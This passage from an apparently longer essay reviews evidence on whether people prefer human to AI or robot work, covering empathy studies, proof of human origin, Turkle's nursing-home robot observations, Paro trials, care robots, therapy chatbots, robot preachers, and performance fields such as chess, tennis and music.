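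The type of product probably matters too. In 2021, before the current generation of AI, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni reported that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly in symbolic consumption, where a purchase is partly a form of self-expression. Visitors can learn something about a person from a print on their wall, but not from a game the person plays alone for a minute or a story ending they buy in private.

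### Comfort from a person or a machine

Games and prints are very different from nursing or therapy, where the human premium might come from the relationship itself. Psychologists have studied supportive messages, which are a closer comparison.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe two experiments that labelled replies as human or AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and sent them a reply from a human or an AI, sometimes with the wrong label. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. The label's effect can be large enough to cancel the AI's advantage in wording. When the labels were correct, people felt equally heard by humans and AI, as Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party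 evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave everyone AI-written replies and varied only the label. People found the replies labelled as human more empathetic, though less so if they suspected the human of using AI to edit them.

Wenger and colleagues tested whether people would choose replies from a human or an AI. In three studies, participants imagined events such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, then picked a reply from a pile marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In a fourth, 148 people wrote about events in their own lives and later received replies from the sources they had chosen. Across the four studies, participants chose humans 57 to 62 per cent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher on a seven-point scale, by more than 0.8 points when undergraduates had written the human replies and by about 0.2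 when the human replies had been selected for their quality, including some by trained crisis responders. Both options were free, so a preference of around 60 to 40 is fairly weak.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found the opposite preference. Between 63 and 76 per cent of participants would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot than with a human stranger. Shi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the findings differ because people worry more about a stranger judging them in a live conversation than in a single written reply.

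The people who did choose a human expected much better emotional support from the human than from the AI, by 1.4 standard deviations, and this belief was the strongest predictor of what people chose. The equal-quality test requires a choice between equals, and they didn't see the two as equal. Many of them may have been avoiding a service they thought was worse, which counts as a technical limit.

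Shi and colleagues assigned conversation partners at random, regardless of what anyone had chosen, so they could see what happened when such people tried AI. Each conversation lasted five minutes, and the final analysis included 944 people. Among those who had asked for AI, people who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied than people who got a human. People who had asked for a human found the AI no more empathetic or enjoyable than a human partner. An automated assessment found the AI's replies equally empathetic whichever partner people had asked for, so the difference wasn't due to how the AI treated them.

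Even so, talking to an AI for five minutes changed what people expected from it. Afterwards, those who had wanted a human rated the AI's emotional support as highly as people who chose AI had rated it before their conversations. Of everyone who had talked to the AI, 70.1 per cent would choose it over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics, the share who would talk to a human about personal issues fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent, while the share who would talk to AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent (people could choose both). Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics. These are questionnaire answers, so we don't know whether anyone called their friends less, but they suggest that some of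 today's preference for humans comes from unfamiliarity with AI. Most people still wanted a human after a month, perhaps because "a human" in this study could mean a friend or a therapist and not just a stranger.

### Proving that a human did the work

Buyers can pay a premium for human work only if they know which work is human. Conlon and Schwardmann asked buyers who saw no labels to estimate the chance that a person had designed each game. The average answer was 58.2 per cent for human games and 59.3 per cent for AI games, so playing a game gave buyers no useful clue to its origin. People had in fact designed 75 per cent of the games. Korinek and Juelfs assumed that nostalgic jobs could survive only if people can tell humans from machines, which for products like these games requires some outside proof.

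Human providers would lose much of the premium if they couldn't prove they were human. Suppose a client would pay $90 for a session of written advice from a human and $60 for an equally good one from a machine. If the client thinks there is a 58 per cent chance that the adviser is human, a session is worth $77.40 to them. A human adviser then earns $12.60 less than the client would have paid with proof, and a machine's owner can collect an extra $17.40 by not disclosing that the adviser is a machine. If humans can't afford to work for $77.40, some will leave. The remaining advisers are then more likely to be machines, so the price falls closer to $60. Economists call this the lemons problem, and *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* applies it to artists.

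McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want governments to treat proof of human origin as labour infrastructure, meaning something workers need to be paid properly, and not just as a luxury label. They consider current tools inadequate. Content credentials, which attach a secure history to a digital file, can record edits and the use of AI but can't show whether a person's judgement was essential to the work, and software for detecting AI text is unreliable. McGurk and Khachaturov would instead have records state who made the final decisions, who is liable for mistakes, and which stages a machine carried out. Workers could take these records from one platform to another.

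They acknowledge that verification could turn into surveillance, that platforms could keep the premium, and that low-paid care workers might not be able to afford certification. They also expect the market for verified human work to support relatively few people. Some of those problems disappear when the service is physical, because a patient can see the nurse in the room. Proof also helps only if buyers will pay a premium for human work, and in the game market they wouldn't pay more for human-made games even though the labels were true.

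### Do the results conflict?

The results differ partly because what people say they prefer doesn't always match what they will pay for. Abel and Johnson found this within a single group of readers, some of whom said they preferred human writing but didn't offer more for it. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Mandel and Imas also used real bids and found that people valued human art more. Exclusivity may be part of the reason, since some of their buyers were bidding for the only copy of a print, while anyone could have a copy of the game or the story.

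The Harvard survey and the game market conflict less than they seem to. Clergy, childcare workers and therapists look after people over months or years, and someone who happily plays a game made by AI may still refuse to leave a child with a machine. The game results cast doubt on using survey answers to predict demand for creative products, but they are little evidence of whether parents would give up a childminder they trust.

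The experiments on comfort address that question more directly, but they involved short exchanges with strangers, and nobody had to pay for a human. A better test would take people who already like their therapist or tutor, give them several months with an AI they come to regard as equally good, and then raise the price of the human until they switch.

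## Observation: care, therapy, religious roles, performance and sport

Machines already do some of the work that people most often say should stay human. Nobody in these settings held price or quality equal between humans and machines, so observation can't isolate a preference for humans, which experiments try to do. But researchers can observe people for months instead of minutes, and some of the people observed badly needed the help.

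### Turkle in the nursing homes

Over several years, Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, took robots to older people in nursing homes and in their own homes, then watched and interviewed them. In *Alone Together* (2011), she writes mostly about two of the robots. My Real Baby was a doll that laughed, cried and acted hungry. Paro is a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to touch and speech, and it cost about $6,000 at the time.

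According to her book, she left four of the dolls in one nursing home for a summer and found seven when she came back, because the nurses had bought more on eBay. *Robotic pets may be bad medicine for melancholy*, an MIT News report on a lecture she gave in 2006, says the staff of a home bought 25. If both accounts describe the same home, the figure in her book is probably more reliable.

Andy, a 76-year-old whose children no longer visited, first treated his doll as a mascot. After three months he renamed it after his ex-wife and talked to it about their divorce. Jonathan, a 74-year-old former computer technician, began by taking his doll apart with a screwdriver. He later confided in it, saying he would rather tell a computer his most private thoughts because it wouldn't ridicule him. After a year, the doll was each man's closest companion. Edna, who was 82 and lived alone, spent most of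 an hour feeding her doll and putting it to bed while her two-year-old great-granddaughter tried to get her attention. She then told the researchers she couldn't imagine ever caring about the doll.

Nurses and attendants mostly welcomed the robots because they had many patients and little time. Tim, whose mother talked to a Paro on her lap, said the robot made it easier for him to leave after a visit.

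Yet when residents could choose between a robot and a conversation with one of the researchers, most chose the researcher. Turkle suspected that many came to the sessions mainly to see her assistants. She thinks Andy would also have preferred to talk to a person, but that Jonathan and Edna preferred the robot. These case studies include no counts or prices, so we can't tell from them how common each reaction was.

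### How people come to accept a performance

Turkle begins her argument by distinguishing two meanings of care. At a 2005 symposium on machines in eldercare, she asked whether a machine could care at all. A physician answered that a machine that bathes you, or talks to you when you are lonely, is a caring computer. Turkle replies that such a machine takes care of someone without caring about them. A bored nurse can pretend to care, but Turkle thinks a robot can only ever perform caring.

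People respond to the robot's performance anyway, partly because looking after something makes them love it. Their standards then shift. Turkle (2014), in *Robot Companions*, describes conversations in which people first say that a robot is better than nothing, because nobody is available for the job. Soon they say that nurses make mistakes and childminders can be abusive, and they come to see the robot as better than anything. Rushed, scripted human care makes this shift easier, because a robot doesn't seem much worse than an attendant working by rote.

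She does not object to robots that deliver medicine, reach high shelves or notice that someone has fallen. But after breaking a bone on icy steps, she was glad that human orderlies wheeled her around the hospital. Although a robot might have managed the route just as well, the orderlies knew how much it hurt when they lifted her, and one gave her a high five when the news was good.

Turkle (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, extends the argument to chatbots that act as friends, lovers and therapists. Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* reports her earlier observation that many people found pretend empathy fairly satisfying even though they knew it wasn't authentic. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), she calls a chatbot's use of "I" its original sin, because nobody is there to care what happens to the user. She also told Hayes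 (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people start to judge other people by what a chatbot can deliver. A friend who is tired or disagrees then seems like a worse product. Cooperman's (2026) review of the book quotes her fear that children who grow up with such companions won't develop the capacity for give and take.

Turkle concludes that machines ought not to fill these roles, even if the people using them are content. This is a moral limit, but her observations weaken the case that a preference limit will protect jobs. If people get used to performed care, they may pay a smaller premium for a human in twenty years than they would today. Similarly, people in the month-long ChatGPT study who discussed personal topics with the chatbot became less inclined to take them to a human.

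Another possible explanation for the nursing home observations is that Andy's preferences never changed and he simply had no visitors. We could test this by giving someone like him a human companion every day and seeing whether he still wanted the doll. Turkle leans towards this explanation when she discusses staffing. She says societies choose how much to spend on care, and that it is backwards to defund it and then announce a shortage of carers. If so, there is unmet demand for human carers, but the people who want them don't set the budget.

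### Paro's benefits and the charge of deception

Residents do seem to benefit from Paro, though the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The largest trial, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017), recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes and compared Paro with usual care and with a plush toy that looked the same. According to Aged Care Guide's *new research shows that robotic animals could be the way to go*, residents with either the robot or the toy spent less time showing no emotion than those receiving usual care, so some of the benefit comes from having something soft to hold. Paro also increased residents' expressions of pleasure relative to usual care.

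*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials of Paro and other social robots, with 2,476 participants. Of seven outcomes, only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, by 0.44 standard deviations. That result lost significance in five of the six reanalyses that each left out one trial. *Wired for companionship* found a larger effect on loneliness, 0.59 standard deviations across 19 studies, but only eight of those studies had a control group.

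Whether care jobs persist depends partly on whether robots reduce the need for staff. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, had staff in six Japanese group homes put Paro, a robotic seal, on a table for an hour and otherwise not get involved. The 85 residents had either one or three sessions a week. After a month, staff's ratings of how burdensome they found residents' symptoms had improved by 3.3 points more in the three-session homes, but the difference in the symptoms themselves could have been due to chance. Staff knew how often Paro had come, no home went without it, and its inventor is one of the researchers. The scale doesn't measure hours of work, so the trial can't show that a home with a Paro could employ fewer people.

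The seal may even lead people to interact more with each other. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, cite a trial in which residents talked to one another more when Paro was in the room than when the home's dog was. They also cite a study of 23 residents, co-written by Turkle herself, which concluded that Paro increased social interaction. They add that it isn't clear what good the robot would do someone left alone with it.

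Sharkey and Wood also answer the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that people can benefit from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about what it is, and that this delusion breaches a duty to see the world accurately. They reply that people can enjoy a machine while knowing it's a machine. One man with dementia, happily stroking a Paro, told it that "whoever made you was very clever". Andy likewise told Turkle that his doll was a toy and not really alive.

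Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, interviewed 22 nursing-home staff and managers in Ireland, one of whom described residents who believed a robot pet was real. Another resident there had become so possessive of the robot that staff were trying to get more. Only seven of the 22 interviewees had used a robot pet, and they mostly described such attachments as something to manage rather than a wrong done to the resident. The reply to Sparrow doesn't answer Turkle's objection, because she worries about people who know a robot has no mind and settle for it anyway.

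### What robots can physically do

Machines have made more progress with companionship than with lifting, even though companionship is supposed to be the most human part of care. Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day, according to *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet APPSO. In November 2026 APPSO reported that AIREC, a humanoid developed by Waseda University and others, had moved a 15-kilogram dummy from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. The dummy's wrists and knees were loosely fastened to make the job easier. AIREC's shoulders aren't yet strong enough to lift a person weighing more than about 50 kilograms. During the transfer, it replayed movements learned in simulation without adjusting them, which would be dangerous if a patient flinched.

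A stronger robot appeared at a competition in a Beijing retirement community that summer. *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026), in the newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), described the two-armed machine lifting a man from a mock care bed into a chair. It can carry 90 kilograms, but its makers had previously tested it only in laboratories and still call it a prototype. Robots from a Shenzhen company are meant to help with toileting, bathing, feeding and dressing, and care homes are trying out similar products.

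In 2026, robots can fetch things, give reminders, watch for falls and support someone's legs while they walk. They can lift a cooperative adult in a demonstration. They can't yet be trusted to wash, turn and dress a frail or frightened person without supervision, and this technical limit protects many care jobs. Robots fall even further short in private homes. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream".

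If engineers overcome this limit, a preference for human carers may not keep the job for humans. Some of the older people Turkle met said they would rather have a robot bathe them, because it would feel less intrusive. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 248 publications, also lists restored privacy among the possible benefits. A patient might want a person only for the conversation after a robot has done the bathing.

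### Therapy

Many people already ask chatbots for emotional advice. In a survey from early 2025 by Ryan McBain and colleagues, 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked one for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and more than nine in ten of those found the advice helpful. Their use of chatbots is weak evidence that they prefer machines, because a chatbot is free and available at midnight, while a therapist is expensive and may have a waiting list.

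Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. They gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among depressed participants with the chatbot and 2.6 points among those waiting. Users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. The trial shows that a chatbot can help, but it didn't compare the chatbot's results with a therapist's, and researchers monitored the conversations for signs of danger.

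Turkle doubts that it could. In the psychoanalytic tradition she draws on, patients replay old conflicts with the therapist, who pushes back, and they benefit from talking about what is happening between them. For example, someone who struggles with control might quarrel over appointment times. A chatbot that soothes and affirms does not push back. Her claim is partly about results, which longer trials comparing chatbots with human therapists could test. A designer could also build a less agreeable chatbot.

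Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The ban resembles a moral limit in form, but the state said it wanted to protect patients from unqualified products and to protect therapists' jobs. The patient-safety reason would weaken if chatbots proved safe. The law also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it does little to stop people from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

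### Religious roles

The Illinois law exempts religious counselling too, which leaves that decision to believers. In 2019, Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, installed Mindar, a humanoid robot that preaches on the Heart Sutra. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard a sermon from either Mindar or a human priest. Those who had heard Mindar found the preacher less credible and gave the temple less money.

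Visitors weren't randomly assigned to the two preachers, but the researchers found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a human and a robot gave the same sermon. Because the words were the same, this experiment comes closer to the equal-quality test than anything Turkle observed. A further experiment suggested that people doubted robot preachers partly because they didn't think the robots had minds. But Mindar delivered a fixed text, and a robot that could answer questions might do better.

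The Catholic Church has taken a position that doesn't depend on how capable AI is. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, says that no AI can genuinely experience empathy. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV told the priests of Rome not to have AI prepare their homilies, because preaching means sharing one's faith and a machine has no faith to share. Presumably some priests had been tempted to use it. A congregation can see who preaches but not who wrote the sermon, so the rule protects the priest's position better than it protects the hours spent writing sermons.

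### Performance and sport

Chess is the usual example of people staying interested in human performers after machines surpass them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the 2024 world championship, which Gukesh Dommaraju won, still had a $2.5 million prize fund. Chess programs have separate championships, which draw a much smaller audience even though the standard of play is far higher. This fits Susskind's point that spectators pay to watch an achievement, and finding a good move isn't much of an achievement for a computer.

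Tennis line judges did difficult work in front of a crowd, but spectators didn't buy tickets to watch them. Wimbledon replaced them with cameras and recorded voices in 2025, after 147 years. That summer an operator accidentally switched the system off during a match, and it missed a ball that had landed out. Wimbledon then changed the system so that operators couldn't switch it off during play, and did not bring back the judges. The French Open kept its line judges that year, so tradition can save such jobs for a while. Tennis spectators wanted human players and accurate results, and only the players' jobs depended on their being human.

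Music has faced this competition for longer. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from an American think tank, says that inventors had automated piano-playing by 1895, and that almost anyone can now hear the best recordings ever made almost for free, yet bars still pay mediocre bands. The United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. But a reader commenting on the essay notes that the population has grown much faster, so the number of musicians per head has fallen by over 40 per cent since 1900. Cinema musicians lost almost all their work once films had sound, because the audience had come for the film.

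So far, listeners have shown little interest in music made entirely by AI. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said that such tracks made up 34 per cent of its daily uploads but only about 0.5 per cent of streams, and that up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. These figures don't clearly show that people were choosing human musicians, because most new tracks by unknown musicians also go unheard, and in a survey Deezer commissioned, 97 per cent of people couldn't tell AI music from human music.

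Some customers will pay to avoid a human. In spring 2025 Obi, an app that compares taxi fares, found that a ride in a driverless Waymo in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, against $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. People took the driverless cars anyway. Novelty and smoother driving may explain some of that, but a passenger who doesn't want to make conversation also benefits from having no driver. For that passenger the human premium is negative, and a ride with a driver would have to cost less than a driverless one to compete.

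Even audiences that insist on human performers don't need many of them. Those 200,000 musicians and composers are roughly one in 800 American workers, and many also teach or have a second job. A single recording or broadcast can reach everyone who wants it, so a larger audience for chess or music mostly raises the incomes of players and singers who are already famous.
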